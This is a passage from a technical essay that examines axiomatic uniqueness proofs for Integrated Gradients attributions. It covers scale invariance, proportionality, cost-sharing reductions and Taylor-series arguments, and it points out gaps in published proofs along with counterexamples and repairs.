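The axiom must also allow negative $c$, which reverses the direction of a scale. Sun and Sundararajan state ASI for positive $c$ only, so a method could first move all the features that increase from baseline to input and then all those that decrease. This method would satisfy both axioms without being IG, because positive rescaling never turns an increase into a decrease, and two features with the same baseline and input values always move in the same direction. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's version excludes it. It is reasonable to want the same explanation whether a feature is recorded as a debt of 5,000 or a balance of −5,000.

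For path methods, ASI has a simple geometric meaning. Take a baseline and an input that differ in every feature. Exactly one choice of units and zero points turns the baseline into $(0,\dots,0)$ and the input into $(1,\dots,1)$. If $\rho$ is the path that the method uses between those two points, ASI forces the attributions for $x'$ and $x$ to be those of the path

$$\gamma_i(t) = x_i' + \Delta_i\,\rho_i(t).$$

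So every path is a stretched copy of one reference path. Conversely, Sun and Sundararajan had proved in 2011 that any method using stretched copies of a single path satisfies ASI, as does any average of such methods.

ASI alone allows any reference path, such as the curve $x_2=x_1^2$. ASI and symmetry together are much stronger than either axiom alone, because every feature goes from 0 to 1 on the reference path and symmetry therefore applies to every pair of features.

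### Proving that the line is straight

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that IG is the only monotone path method that satisfies symmetry and ASI. The proof starts with two features $i$ and $j$ that both go from 0 to 1. Suppose that $\gamma_i(t)>\gamma_j(t)$ at some time, and let $(t_a,t_b)$ be the longest interval around that time on which $\gamma_i>\gamma_j$. The two features must be equal at both ends of the interval, with common values $g_a$ at $t_a$ and $g_b$ at $t_b$.

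The test function is the product of the two features, clipped from below and above:

$$F(x)=\begin{cases} g_a^2 & \text{if } x_ix_j\le g_a^2,\\ x_ix_j & \text{if } g_a^2\le x_ix_j\le g_b^2,\\ g_b^2 & \text{if } x_ix_j\ge g_b^2.\end{cases}$$

Swapping $i$ and $j$ doesn't change this function. It can be built by applying ReLUs to the product $x_ix_j$, so it belongs to the class of models in the theorem, which allows smooth operations such as multiplication as well as ReLUs. Because the path is monotone, the product is at most $g_a^2$ before $t_a$ and at least $g_b^2$ after $t_b$, so $F$ changes only while feature $i$ is ahead. Therefore

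$$A_i=\int_{t_a}^{t_b}\gamma_j\,d\gamma_i \;<\; \int_{t_a}^{t_b}\gamma_i\,d\gamma_i = \frac{g_b^2-g_a^2}{2} = \int_{t_a}^{t_b}\gamma_j\,d\gamma_j \;<\; \int_{t_a}^{t_b}\gamma_i\,d\gamma_j = A_j.$$

The feature that is ahead on the path receives less attribution, because the factor multiplying its change is smaller. Symmetry requires $A_i=A_j$, so neither feature can ever be ahead.

The path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ through the corners $(\tfrac12,0)$ and $(\tfrac12,1)$ shows why the clipping is needed. For the plain product $x_1x_2$, it gives the same attributions as IG, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, because its deviations on either side of the diagonal cancel. The first deviation ends at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, where the product is $\tfrac14$. If we clip the product at $\tfrac14$, the output rises only while $x_2$ rises from 0 to $\tfrac12$, and the attributions are $(0,\tfrac14)$.

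Sundararajan and colleagues compared the two partial derivatives along the path but left out the speeds at which the features move. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn made the same omission in their 2023 preprint. A larger derivative does not guarantee a larger attribution, because the feature may barely move while its derivative is large. The published proof avoids this problem by comparing both attributions with the middle term of the chain of inequalities, $(g_b^2-g_a^2)/2$.

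So the features move together, though possibly at varying speed. The published proof writes both coordinates as $t$, which is harmless because the attributions depend only on the curve, not the speed along it.

What remains is to extend the result to any baseline and input. A feature that does not change stays still on a monotone path and gets zero, as in IG. If only one feature changes, completeness gives it the whole change in output, again as in IG. Otherwise, choose $T$ so that every changed feature goes from 0 to 1 and every unchanged feature stays at 0. In the new coordinates the changed features move together, so by ASI

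$$A_i(x,x',F)=\int_0^1 \partial_i(F\circ T^{-1})\big(t\,T(x)\big)\,dt = \Delta_i\int_0^1\partial_iF(x'+t\Delta)\,dt = \mathrm{IG}_i(x,x',F).$$

The factor $\Delta_i$ comes from the chain rule, because one new unit of feature $i$ equals $\Delta_i$ old units.

### Must the model accept zeros and ones?

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define their models on a box, which specifies a range of values for each feature. Their version of ASI applies only if $x$, $x'$, $T(x)$ and $T(x')$ all lie in that box. But their proof maps the baseline and the input to zeros and ones without checking that the box contains these points. The box excludes them if, for example, one feature is a body temperature between 35 and 42 °C.

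The same argument works with values other than 0 and 1 if all features have the same range, as pixels do. We can then choose $T$ so that every changed feature goes from one end of the range to the other.

But if the ranges do not overlap, the theorem is false as stated. Suppose the first feature lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 2 and 3. The two can never be equal, even after a change of units that stays within the box. Symmetry therefore never applies, and stretched copies of the curve $x_2=x_1^2$ satisfy both axioms. For $F=x_1(x_2-2)$, baseline $(0,2)$ and input $(1,3)$, the stretched curve gives attributions $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$, while IG gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

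The simplest fix is to define models and attribution methods for all real numbers, as Sun and Sundararajan do. This is a mild requirement, because the path from 0 to 1 in the new coordinates is just the path from the old baseline to the old input, relabeled. The proof therefore never relies on how the original model behaves at a body temperature of 0 °C. The gap is in how the theorem is stated and does not affect the main idea.

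### How natural is ASI?

ASI is easy to defend for measured quantities, because an attribution that depended on the choice of scale would partly describe that choice and not the model. Sun and Sundararajan give the examples of advertising costs, stated per thousand or per million views, and a basketball player's accuracy, stated as a fraction or a percentage. Sundararajan and Najmi extend the argument to machine-learning models with the example of temperature.

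Affine scale invariance is harder to justify for pixels, because they all share one scale. When an engineer converts brightness from 0–255 to 0–1, every pixel changes at once. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's bent path gives the same attributions after this conversion, since a common rescaling multiplies all of the path's exponents by the same factor, which changes the speed along the path but not its shape. To exclude this path, we have to rescale one pixel without its neighbours, which nobody has a practical reason to do. One can reply that an attribution method is a general rule for functions and should not depend on whether its inputs are pixels or prices. I find this reply reasonable, but it is a reason to have one method for all models and gives little insight into what makes a good explanation of an image.

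Language models represent words as lists of numbers called embeddings. Training sets the scale of each coordinate more or less arbitrarily, and the next layer can compensate for any rescaling, so it makes sense to ignore scale. But the next layer can compensate equally well for a rotation that mixes the coordinates, and affine scale invariance does not cover rotations.

ASI also covers only affine changes, although many conventional scale choices are not affine. Suppose a model values a square plot of land as its area times the price per square metre, and both rise from 0 to 1. IG gives each feature half of the increase. If the same plot enters the model by its side length $s$, the value is $s^2p$, and IG gives two thirds to the side length and one third to the price. The baseline Shapley value gives half to each feature in both cases, because it uses only the outputs at combinations of baseline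 and input values. Anyone who accepts ASI because scales are conventional therefore needs a reason to stop at affine changes. The natural reason is that IG moves each feature in equal steps, so it needs a scale on which equal differences are comparable. Affine changes preserve that property, but the axiom does not settle whether area or side length has it.

### Why only one path?

The theorem assumes a single path, and this assumption excludes the baseline Shapley value. That method preserves symmetry, and it satisfies ASI because it averages over stretched copies of fixed paths. Every fixed mixture of it with IG also has both properties.

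Symmetry and ASI permit both IG and the baseline Shapley value, which can give very different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. On the straight line, $x_1$ is always the smaller feature, so IG attributes the whole increase to it and gives $(1,0)$. The baseline Shapley value gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ because the output stays at 0 until both features have switched to their input values.

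Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend the restriction by noting that a single path requires the least computation of any ensemble, whereas the exact Shapley value takes exponentially many steps in the number of features. This is a serious practical advantage for images but hardly matters for small models. Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes model has ten features, so the exact baseline Shapley value needs only $2^{10}=1{,}024$ evaluations.

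Needing less computation is also a weak reason to call the answer from a single path correct over the average from two. With two features, we can average the attributions along the curve $x_2=x_1^2$ and its mirror image $x_1=x_2^2$, stretching both curves to fit any baseline and input. This method satisfies symmetry and ASI and takes only about twice as much computation as IG, but it gives $(0.35,0.65)$ for $x_1x_2^2$ instead of $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$.

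A better reason for using a single path would be that the features actually moved along one. For example, a firm may want to explain why its spending rose between January and December. The amounts it bought and the prices it paid followed a particular path over those months, but the firm's records determine that path, and it will rarely be a straight line.

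## Proportionality and affine scale invariance

Symmetry and affine scale invariance (ASI) single out IG only if we assume a single path from the start. Another theorem of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn needs no assumption about paths. In place of symmetry it uses a condition on one special kind of model. An attribution method satisfies *proportionality* if, for a zero baseline and any model that depends only on the sum of its features, $F(x)=G(x_1+\dots+x_n)$, there is a number $c$ with

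$$A_i(x,0,F)=c\,x_i \quad\text{for every feature } i.$$

The number $c$ may depend on the model and the input, but it must be the same for all features. Completeness then determines $c$ unless the feature values sum to zero.

For $F=(x_1+x_2)^3$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,2)$, the output rises from 0 to 27, so proportionality and completeness require the attributions $(9,18)$. IG gives these values because the two partial derivatives are equal everywhere, so the attributions differ only through the factor $\Delta_i$. The baseline Shapley value gives $(10,17)$. Switching $x_1$ from its baseline value to its input value adds 1 if it goes first and 19 if it goes second, which averages to 10, while switching $x_2$ adds 8 or 26, which averages to 17. Proportionality therefore excludes the baseline Shapley value, which satisfies every other axiom in the theorem.

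### Average cost pricing

The condition comes from economics. When several customers buy the same good, average cost pricing charges everyone the same price per unit, which is the total cost divided by the total quantity. If producing $q$ litres costs $q^3$ dollars and two customers order 1 and 2 litres, they pay 9 and 18 dollars respectively.

With unlike goods, there is no total quantity to divide the cost by. *Cost sharing*, a paper on nondifferentiable cost functions, recounts how Billera and colleagues used Aumann and Shapley's theory to set telephone rates in 1978. Four years later, Billera and Heath, as well as Mirman and Tauman, justified the resulting prices in purely economic terms. In *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, Moulin (2002) treats average cost pricing for like goods and the Aumann–Shapley rule for unlike goods as versions of simple proportional division.

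Friedman and Moulin (1999), in *Three methods to share joint costs or surplus*, proved a theorem that later papers on attribution rely on. It concerns cost-sharing methods that satisfy dummy and additivity, where additivity means that the shares for the sum of two cost functions are the sums of the shares for each function. Among these methods, only the Aumann–Shapley rule satisfies both scale invariance and average cost pricing for like goods. The rule violates demand monotonicity, under which a customer who orders more never pays less, because no additive method with dummy can combine that property with average cost pricing.

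### The reduction to cost sharing

Sundararajan and Najmi tried to carry this theorem over to attribution in 2020. Their reduction takes any attribution problem and uses ASI to shift the baseline to zero and to reverse every feature that decreases, so that no input value is negative. It then writes the model as a difference of two non-decreasing functions, $F=F_1-F_2$, where $F_2$ is linear and steep enough to make $F_1=F+F_2$ non-decreasing. By linearity,

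$$A(F)=A(F_1)-A(F_2).$$

For example, for $F=x_1x_2^2-x_1$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, we can take $F_1=x_1x_2^2+x_2$ and $F_2=x_1+x_2$. IG gives $(\tfrac13,\tfrac53)$ for $F_1$ and $(1,1)$ for $F_2$, and the first minus the second is $(-\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$, as before.

Sundararajan and Najmi concluded that for any method with linearity and ASI, every attribution is the difference between the cost shares in two cost-sharing problems. They then applied Friedman and Moulin's theorem to both problems and concluded that IG is the only method with linearity, dummy, ASI, proportionality and symmetry.

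In 2022, Lundstrom and colleagues found the same gap here as in the 2017 argument: nothing guarantees that the attributions for $F_1$ and $F_2$ are non-negative, as cost shares must be. Their counterexample has a single feature and gets the sign wrong:

$$A(x,x',F)=F(x')-F(x).$$

This method is linear, and it satisfies ASI because a change of units does not affect the outputs. For $F(y)=y$, baseline 0 and input 1, its attribution is $-1$. If the reduction were correct, $-1$ would be the difference between two non-negative attributions, each for a non-decreasing function with baseline zero. But the method never gives such a function a positive attribution, so both attributions would be zero, and their difference could not be $-1$.

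The counterexample refutes the reduction itself, the claim that linearity and ASI are enough to turn any attribution into a difference of cost shares. It bears less on the uniqueness of IG, because it violates completeness. It satisfies all the axioms that Sundararajan and Najmi list for IG, but only because the list omits completeness. Even a method that gives every feature zero would satisfy the list as printed. Sundararajan and Najmi describe completeness as part of the framing of the attribution problem, so they probably took it for granted.

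Lundstrom and colleagues fixed the reduction by adding non-decreasing positivity (NDP), which ensures that the attributions for $F_1$ and $F_2$ are nonnegative. Sun and Sundararajan had included a similar condition in their 2011 uniqueness theorem, but the 2020 reduction left it out.

### The theorem and its published proof

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state in their Theorem 9 that IG is the only attribution method that satisfies linearity, ASI, completeness, NDP and proportionality. They don't need to assume dummy or a path method, because IG satisfies dummy and is a path method.

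The published proof goes through four stages.

1. If the baseline is zero, no input value is negative and $F$ is non-decreasing, then NDP makes every attribution non-negative. The method is then a cost-sharing method, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn cite Friedman and Moulin's theorem to conclude that it must be IG.
2. For any other smooth model, with baseline $(0,\dots,0)$ and input $(1,\dots,1)$, adding and subtracting a linear function, as in the reduction, gives the same result.
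3. ASI carries the result to other baselines and inputs, as it does in the theorem about single paths.
4. For a network with ReLUs, we approximate the partial derivative with respect to feature $i$ from below by those of smooth models. NDP implies that the attribution for the network is at least as large as the attributions for these models, which tend to that of IG. Approximating from above gives the opposite inequality.

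The weak point is the citation in the first stage. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restate Friedman and Moulin's theorem without additivity and dummy, and in that form it is false. Wang (2002), in *Proportionally adjusted marginal pricing method to share joint costs*, describes a method that divides the total cost in proportion to each demand times its marginal cost:

$$A_i=\frac{x_i\,\partial_iF(x)}{\sum_j x_j\,\partial_jF(x)}\,F(x).$$

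Wang's method satisfies proportionality and scale invariance, and its shares are non-negative and sum to the total cost, but it differs from IG. For $F=x_1+x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$, the marginal costs are 1 and 2, so Wang's method gives $(\tfrac23,\tfrac43)$. IG gives $(1,1)$, as does any additive method that satisfies dummy and completeness.

Additivity is easy to restore because it is part of linearity, but dummy is not among the theorem's axioms, so one would have to derive it first or find a proof that does not need it. An older result that does not assume dummy suggests that such a proof exists. According to *Marginal cost price rule for homogeneous cost functions* (2002), Mirman and Tauman showed that cost sharing, additivity, rescaling invariance, monotonicity and consistency determine the Aumann–Shapley prices. Consistency ties the prices of several goods to the price of a single one, much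 as proportionality does.

### Every polynomial, without NDP or dummy

The following derivation is independent of the published proof and closes the gap. It shows that linearity, ASI, completeness and proportionality are enough to determine the attributions for every polynomial. As in the repaired version of the single-path theorem, we assume that models accept all real numbers.

Start with baseline $(0,\dots,0)$, input $(1,\dots,1)$ and a power of a weighted sum,

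$$F(y)=(w_1y_1+\dots+w_ny_n)^k,\qquad w_i>0,\quad k\ge1.$$

Now change the units so that feature $i$ has the value $w_iy_i$ instead of $y_i$. In these units the model is the $k$-th power of the plain sum, and the input is $(w_1,\dots,w_n)$. ASI leaves the attributions unchanged, so proportionality and completeness give

$$A_i=\frac{w_i}{W}\,W^k=w_iW^{k-1},\qquad W=w_1+\dots+w_n.$$

IG satisfies the same four axioms, so it must give the same answer. Linearity then implies that any method satisfying these axioms agrees with IG on every linear combination of such powers.

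The last step is to show that these combinations include every polynomial. The coefficient of a product $y_1^{m_1}\cdots y_n^{m_n}$ in the power above is a positive constant times $w_1^{m_1}\cdots w_n^{m_n}$. If the powers did not span all homogeneous polynomials of degree $k$, their coefficients would all satisfy the same non-trivial linear equation. Its left side would be a polynomial in the weights that is zero for all positive weights, so all its coefficients would be zero, which contradicts the equation being non-trivial. The powers of degree $k$ therefore span all homogeneous polynomials of that degree, and adding different degrees gives every polynomial without a constant term. A constant is also a function of the sum, and every feature gets zero because the output does not change.

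Affine scale invariance extends the result to any other baseline and input. A feature with the same value in both has input value 0 instead of 1 in the new coordinates, so proportionality gives it zero attribution.

We can check this with $x_1x_2^2$, which is a combination of four cubes:

$$x_1x_2^2=\tfrac16\Big[3(x_1+x_2)^3-8(x_1+2x_2)^3+7(x_1+3x_2)^3-2(x_1+4x_2)^3\Big].$$

The table gives the attributions for each cube with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$.

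| Function | Coefficient | To $x_1$ | To $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1+x_2)^3$ | $3/6$ | $4$ | $4$ |
| $(x_1+2x_2)^3$ | $-8/6$ | $9$ | $18$ |
| $(x_1+3x_2)^3$ | $7/6$ | $16$ | $48$ |
| $(x_1+4x_2)^3$ | $-2/6$ | $25$ | $100$ |
| $x_1x_2^2$ | | $1/3$ | $2/3$ |

The attributions for $(x_1+2x_2)^3$ match those of the earlier example, $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(1,2)$, in different units. Combining the four rows gives $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$, which is also IG's result.

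Dummy emerges in the same way. The function $x_1^2$ equals $3(x_1+x_2)^2-3(x_1+2x_2)^2+(x_1+3x_2)^2$. In the three squares $x_2$ gets 2, 6 and 12, and $3\cdot2-3\cdot6+12=0$.

Completeness is essential to the theorem because multiplying each feature's change by its partial derivative at the input, $A_i=\Delta_i\,\partial_iF(x)$, satisfies the other four axioms, including NDP. Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, characterize a family of pricing rules that contains both marginal cost prices, the economic counterpart of this method, and Aumann–Shapley prices. Within that family, the requirement that prices cover the cost singles out Aumann–Shapley prices.

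### What NDP adds

NDP is only needed to get from polynomials to other functions. Use coordinates in which the baseline is $(0,\dots,0)$ and every changed feature has input value 1. If $F$ has continuous partial derivatives, there is a polynomial $P$ whose partial derivatives all lie within $\varepsilon$ of those of $F$ between baseline and input. Then both

$$F-P+\varepsilon\sum_j y_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad P-F+\varepsilon\sum_j y_j$$

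are non-decreasing from baseline to input, so NDP makes their attributions non-negative. The linear term is a polynomial, so it contributes at most $\varepsilon$ to each attribution. It follows that $A_i(F)$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $A_i(P)$, which equals $\mathrm{IG}_i(P)$, and this in turn lies within $\varepsilon$ of $\mathrm{IG}_i(F)$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, $A_i(F)=\mathrm{IG}_i(F)$. Together with the fourth stage of the published proof, this gives the full theorem without citing Friedman and Moulin.

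One might hope to drop NDP altogether, since polynomials can approximate any continuous function. But a method can agree with IG on all smooth models and still go wrong where a ReLU network has a corner. For two features that both change, take baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$ in the new coordinates, and look at the point $p=(\tfrac14,\tfrac34)$. For a direction $v$, let

$$s_v(F)=\lim_{h\to0}\frac{F(p+hv)-F(p-hv)}{2h},\qquad K(F)=s_{(1,0)}(F)+s_{(0,1)}(F)-s_{(1,1)}(F).$$

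If $F$ is differentiable at $p$, the slope in direction $(1,1)$ is the sum of the other two, so $K(F)=0$. The same holds if $F$ is a function of a weighted sum with a kink at $p$, because averaging the slopes on both sides restores the relation. Now take IG, add $K(F)$ to the attribution of the first feature and subtract it from that of the second. The new method satisfies linearity, completeness, ASI and proportionality. Yet for

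$$F(y)=\max(0,\;y_1-\tfrac14,\;y_2-\tfrac34)$$

we have $K(F)=\tfrac12$, and the method gives $(1.25,-0.5)$ where IG gives $(0.75,0)$. The function never falls when a feature rises, so NDP excludes the negative attribution.

The method also satisfies the dummy axiom, and it preserves symmetry if we subtract from $K(F)$ the corresponding quantity at the mirror point $(\tfrac34,\tfrac14)$. So Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness claim would still fail for ReLU networks if we added completeness to their list of axioms.

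### Features of the same kind

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain proportionality with the example of a pooled investment. If the return depends only on the total invested, each person should receive a share of the return proportional to their contribution. They say the principle does not always apply when people contribute different kinds of things, and they admit that at first glance it makes more sense for sharing costs than for explaining models.

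Some models do have features of the same kind. Suppose a credit model uses only a customer's total savings, with 1,000 dollars at one bank and 2,000 at another. If we record the larger account as two accounts of 1,000 each, all three accounts are interchangeable, and symmetry gives them equal attributions. If splitting an account does not affect what the others get, the 2,000-dollar account must receive twice as much as the 1,000-dollar account, as proportionality requires. Baseline Shapley attributions can change when an account is split, which is hard to defend because the dollars are identical however the analyst groups them. For example, if the model outputs the cube of the total (in thousands), each of the three small accounts gets 9, but merging two of them produces an account that gets 17 instead of 18.

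This argument does not apply to a model that adds income and years of employment, because a piece of one is not interchangeable with a piece of the other. Whether such a model uses a plain sum also depends on the units. A model that adds income in thousands of dollars to years of employment uses a plain sum, but the same model with income in dollars uses a weighted sum.

The axiom as stated applies to every function of the plain sum, regardless of this distinction. ASI extends it to every function of a weighted sum, $F(x)=G(w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n)$, and to every baseline, with attributions proportional to $w_i\Delta_i$. The extended axiom covers every logistic regression and every single neuron, however different their inputs are. The polynomial derivation uses sums with many different weights, so it needs this extension, and accepting proportionality only for features of the same kind would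 not be enough.

So the theorem combines axioms that suit different kinds of data. Proportionality is natural for pixels, which are all of one kind, and ASI is natural for quantities in arbitrary units, such as income and employment. If we require invariance only under a common change of scale, which seems reasonable for pixels, uniqueness fails. For example, a method for two pixels could use the baseline Shapley value when both change by the same amount and IG otherwise. This method satisfies linearity, completeness, NDP and proportionality. Proportionality holds because it only requires pixels that change equally to get equal shares of any function of their sum, and the baseline Shapley value gives them equal shares. But the method differs from IG, since it gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ for $x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$.

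Sundararajan and Najmi give a more practical argument for proportionality on images. They argue that it forces a smooth transition from baseline to input, so with a black baseline the intermediate images are darker versions of the original. The baseline Shapley value instead uses images in which some pixels have their original values and the rest are black. This is a good reason to prefer IG's path for images, but accepting it doesn't require any view on how to divide the value of a function of a sum among its inputs.

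### Contributions that cancel

One could argue that the model gives unlike features a common unit. A logistic regression, for example, converts income and debt into points on a single score, and a point has the same effect on the output whichever feature it comes from. It then seems fair to divide the change in output among the features in proportion to the points each contributes.

I find this persuasive when all the contributions have the same sign, but the results can be strange when the signs differ. Suppose a model predicts the probability of repayment as $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where the score $s$ is 0 at the baseline. The applicant's income adds 6 points and her debt subtracts 5, so the score rises to 1 and the probability rises from 0.50 to about 0.73. Proportionality divides the increase of 0.23 in the ratio $6:-5$, which gives income about 1.39 and debt about $-1.16$. Income is credited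 with raising the probability by 139 percentage points, even though a probability cannot exceed 100%. The baseline Shapley value gives income about 0.61 and debt about $-0.38$.

IG gives such large numbers because the score moves only from 0 to 1 along the straight line, where the curve is steep, so all 6 points from income count at nearly the maximum slope. The baseline Shapley value also uses the scores 6 and $-5$, where the curve is almost flat. A loan officer who asks how much the applicant's income mattered would probably find the Shapley value of 0.61 easier to interpret.

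## A rule for monomials and a continuity condition

The theorem on proportionality determines the attributions for $x_1x_2^2$ only indirectly, by writing it as a combination of cubes. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, took a more direct route. They first decide how to divide the value of the simplest products and then extend the answer to other models by approximation. (The conference version has the title *A Unifying Framework to the Analysis of Interaction Methods using Synergy Functions*.)

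The simple products are *monomials* centred at the baseline,

$$(y-x')^m=(y_1-x_1')^{m_1}\cdots(y_n-x_n')^{m_n},$$

where the exponents $m_i$ are whole numbers, possibly zero. The Taylor series of a smooth model around the baseline is a weighted sum of such monomials. If a method is linear, its attributions for monomials determine its attributions for every finite part of the series. A continuity condition then has to carry them over to the model itself.

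### Shares in proportion to exponents

IG has a simple rule for monomials. Write $|m|$ for the sum of the exponents and $\Delta^m$ for the value of the monomial at the input. On the straight line every distance from the baseline is $t$ times its final value, so for a feature with $m_i>0$ that changes,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\Delta_i\int_0^1 m_i\,t^{|m|-1}\,\frac{\Delta^m}{\Delta_i}\,dt=\frac{m_i}{|m|}\,\Delta^m.$$

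Each feature's share is its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents, because all distances grow by the same percentage at any moment. When each grows by 1%, the factor with exponent $m_i$ grows by about $m_i$% and the whole product by about $|m|$%.

The baseline Shapley value does not depend on the exponents. A monomial stays at zero until the last feature it contains has switched to its input value, so in each order that feature gets the monomial's full value. If the monomial contains $k$ features, each of them comes last in $1/k$ of the orders, so they all get equal shares.

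Lundstrom and Razaviyayn compare IG with the baseline Shapley value on $F=(x_1-x_1')^{100}(x_2-x_2')$, using an input that exceeds the baseline by 2 in both features. The output rises from 0 to $2^{101}$. IG attributes $\tfrac{100}{101}\cdot2^{101}$ to the first feature and $\tfrac1{101}\cdot2^{101}$ to the second, while the baseline Shapley value attributes $2^{100}$ to each. They call the equal split unsophisticated and intuitively incorrect.

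Linearity extends both rules to polynomials. The table shows the results for $x_1x_2+x_1^2x_2+x_1x_2x_3^2$, an example from *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), with baseline $(0,0,0)$ and input $(1,1,1)$.

| Term | IG | Baseline Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | $(1/2,\ 1/2,\ 0)$ | $(1/2,\ 1/2,\ 0)$ |
| $x_1^2x_2$ | $(2/3,\ 1/3,\ 0)$ | $(1/2,\ 1/2,\ 0)$ |
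| $x_1x_2x_3^2$ | $(1/4,\ 1/4,\ 1/2)$ | $(1/3,\ 1/3,\ 1/3)$ |
| Total | $(17/12,\ 13/12,\ 1/2)$ | $(4/3,\ 4/3,\ 1/3)$ |

The exponent rule is older than the uniqueness theorem. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) showed that IG gives each feature half of a second-order interaction, and the 2021 paper stated the rule for all orders. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) described each method by the weights it gives to the Taylor terms. In this description, IG and the baseline Shapley value agree on all terms of degree one and two, so they give the same attributions for every quadratic model and can differ only on terms of degree three or higher.

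### Pure interactions

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn place monomials within a more general decomposition. A *synergy function*, or pure interaction, of a group of features depends on exactly those features and is zero whenever one of them is at its baseline value. For two features, the synergy is

$$F(x_1,x_2)-F(x_1,x_2')-F(x_1',x_2)+F(x_1',x_2').$$

For $F=a+bx_1^2+c\sin x_2+dx_1x_2^2$ with a zero baseline, the synergy of $x_1$ alone is $bx_1^2$, the synergy of $x_2$ alone is $c\sin x_2$, and the synergy of the pair is $dx_1x_2^2$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that every model is a sum of synergy functions in exactly one way.

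The baseline Shapley value divides each synergy equally among the features in the group, so it depends only on the synergy's value at the input. IG also depends on the synergy's shape. If the pair's synergy were $dx_1^2x_2$ instead of $dx_1x_2^2$, its value at $(1,1)$ would still be $d$, but IG would give two thirds of it to $x_1$ instead of one third.

### The theorem and its missing axiom

Let $T_l$ be the Taylor polynomial of $F$ around the baseline, with all terms up to degree $l$. The continuity condition requires

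$$\lim_{l\to\infty}A(x,x',T_l)=A(x,x',F).$$

Theorem 12 of the 2025 paper states that IG is the only attribution method for real-analytic functions that satisfies the continuity condition and divides the credit for each monomial among its variables in proportion to their exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn take the result from Corollary 3 of their 2023 paper.

The two versions differ only in that Corollary 3 lists linearity as an assumption and Theorem 12 omits it. The summary table at the end of the 2025 paper correctly marks linearity for Theorem 12, which is false without it. One counterexample is the method that uses IG for every monomial and the baseline Shapley value for every other model. It follows the exponent rule, and it satisfies the continuity condition wherever the Taylor series converges. If a model has infinitely many Taylor terms, its Taylor polynomials eventually contain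 more than one term, so the method uses the baseline Shapley value for both the polynomials and the model. But for $x_1x_2^2+x_1$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the method gives $(\tfrac32,\tfrac12)$, whereas IG gives $(\tfrac43,\tfrac23)$.

The proof of uniqueness uses linearity to write the attributions for $T_l$ as weighted sums of the attributions for its monomials. By the continuity condition, the limit of these sums is the attribution for $F$. The argument doesn't depend on how the method divides monomials, so in 2023 Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved more generally that any linear method satisfying the continuity condition is determined by its attributions for monomials. The axioms for IG need not include completeness or dummy, because the exponent rule already implies both for polynomials.

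### Where the Taylor series diverges

It remains to show that IG satisfies the continuity condition, and for many real-analytic functions it does not. Take a single feature, $F(x)=1/(1+x^2)$, with baseline 0 and input 2. The function is smooth and real-analytic on the whole line, and its Taylor series around the baseline is

$$1-x^2+x^4-x^6+\dots,$$

which converges only for $|x|<1$. At $x=2$ the Taylor polynomials of degree 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 have the values 1, −3, 13, −51 and 205. The only feature gets the whole change in output, so IG's attributions for these polynomials are 0, −4, 12, −52 and 204. The attribution for $F$ itself is $\tfrac15-1=-0.8$, and the sequence does not approach it.

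Completeness alone determines all of these numbers, so over the class of all real-analytic functions, the continuity condition excludes every method that satisfies completeness, including IG. Theorem 12 is false as stated, and adding linearity does not fix it, because no linear method satisfies both of the theorem's conditions.

The error comes from the definition of the function class. In 2023, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defined the class as the functions that are real-analytic on the box of possible inputs, and took it as well known that the Taylor series around the baseline converges on the whole box. But a function is real-analytic if its Taylor series around each point converges to it in some neighbourhood of that point, which may be much smaller than the box. Their proof that IG satisfies the condition uses uniform convergence of the partial derivatives, which fails in the example. The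 2025 paper keeps both the definition and the assumption.

Ordinary networks have the same problem. Sigmoid, mish and swish units and softmax layers are real-analytic, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn say, but the Taylor series of a function of one variable converges only up to the distance of the nearest singularity in the complex plane. For $1/(1+x^2)$ the singularities are at $\pm i$, at distance 1 from the baseline. For the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-s})$ the nearest are at $\pm\pi i$, so the series around $s=0$ converges only for $|s|<\pi\approx3.14$. The radius of convergence is $\pi/2\approx1.57$ for $\tanh s$ and about 0.16 for a unit that computes $\tanh(10x)$.

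Even a logistic regression can exceed these limits. In the earlier repayment model, an applicant might differ from the baseline only in her income, which raises her score from 0 to 6. The model's probability is then 0.998, but the Taylor polynomials of degree 1, 3, 5 and 7 give 2.0, −2.5, 13.7 and −45.3, and the values keep growing in magnitude. In a deep network, a single hidden unit that moves too far from its baseline activation can also make the series diverge. Replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, does not help, because the range of convergence shrinks as the approximation improves.

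The same problem arises outside this theorem. Deng and colleagues begin with a finite expansion and an error term, but their formula for IG sums over terms of every order, so it also requires the series to converge. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) likewise describes most popular gradient-based methods through an infinite Taylor expansion around the baseline. The rule for each monomial is still correct, but the terms may not add up to the network's attributions.

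### Two ways to repair it

One repair is to restrict the theorem to models whose Taylor series around the baseline, and the series for their partial derivatives, converge uniformly on the box. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's proof then works as written. The restricted theorem covers polynomials, exponentials and sines, but it leaves out most networks with sigmoid or tanh units unless the input is close to the baseline.

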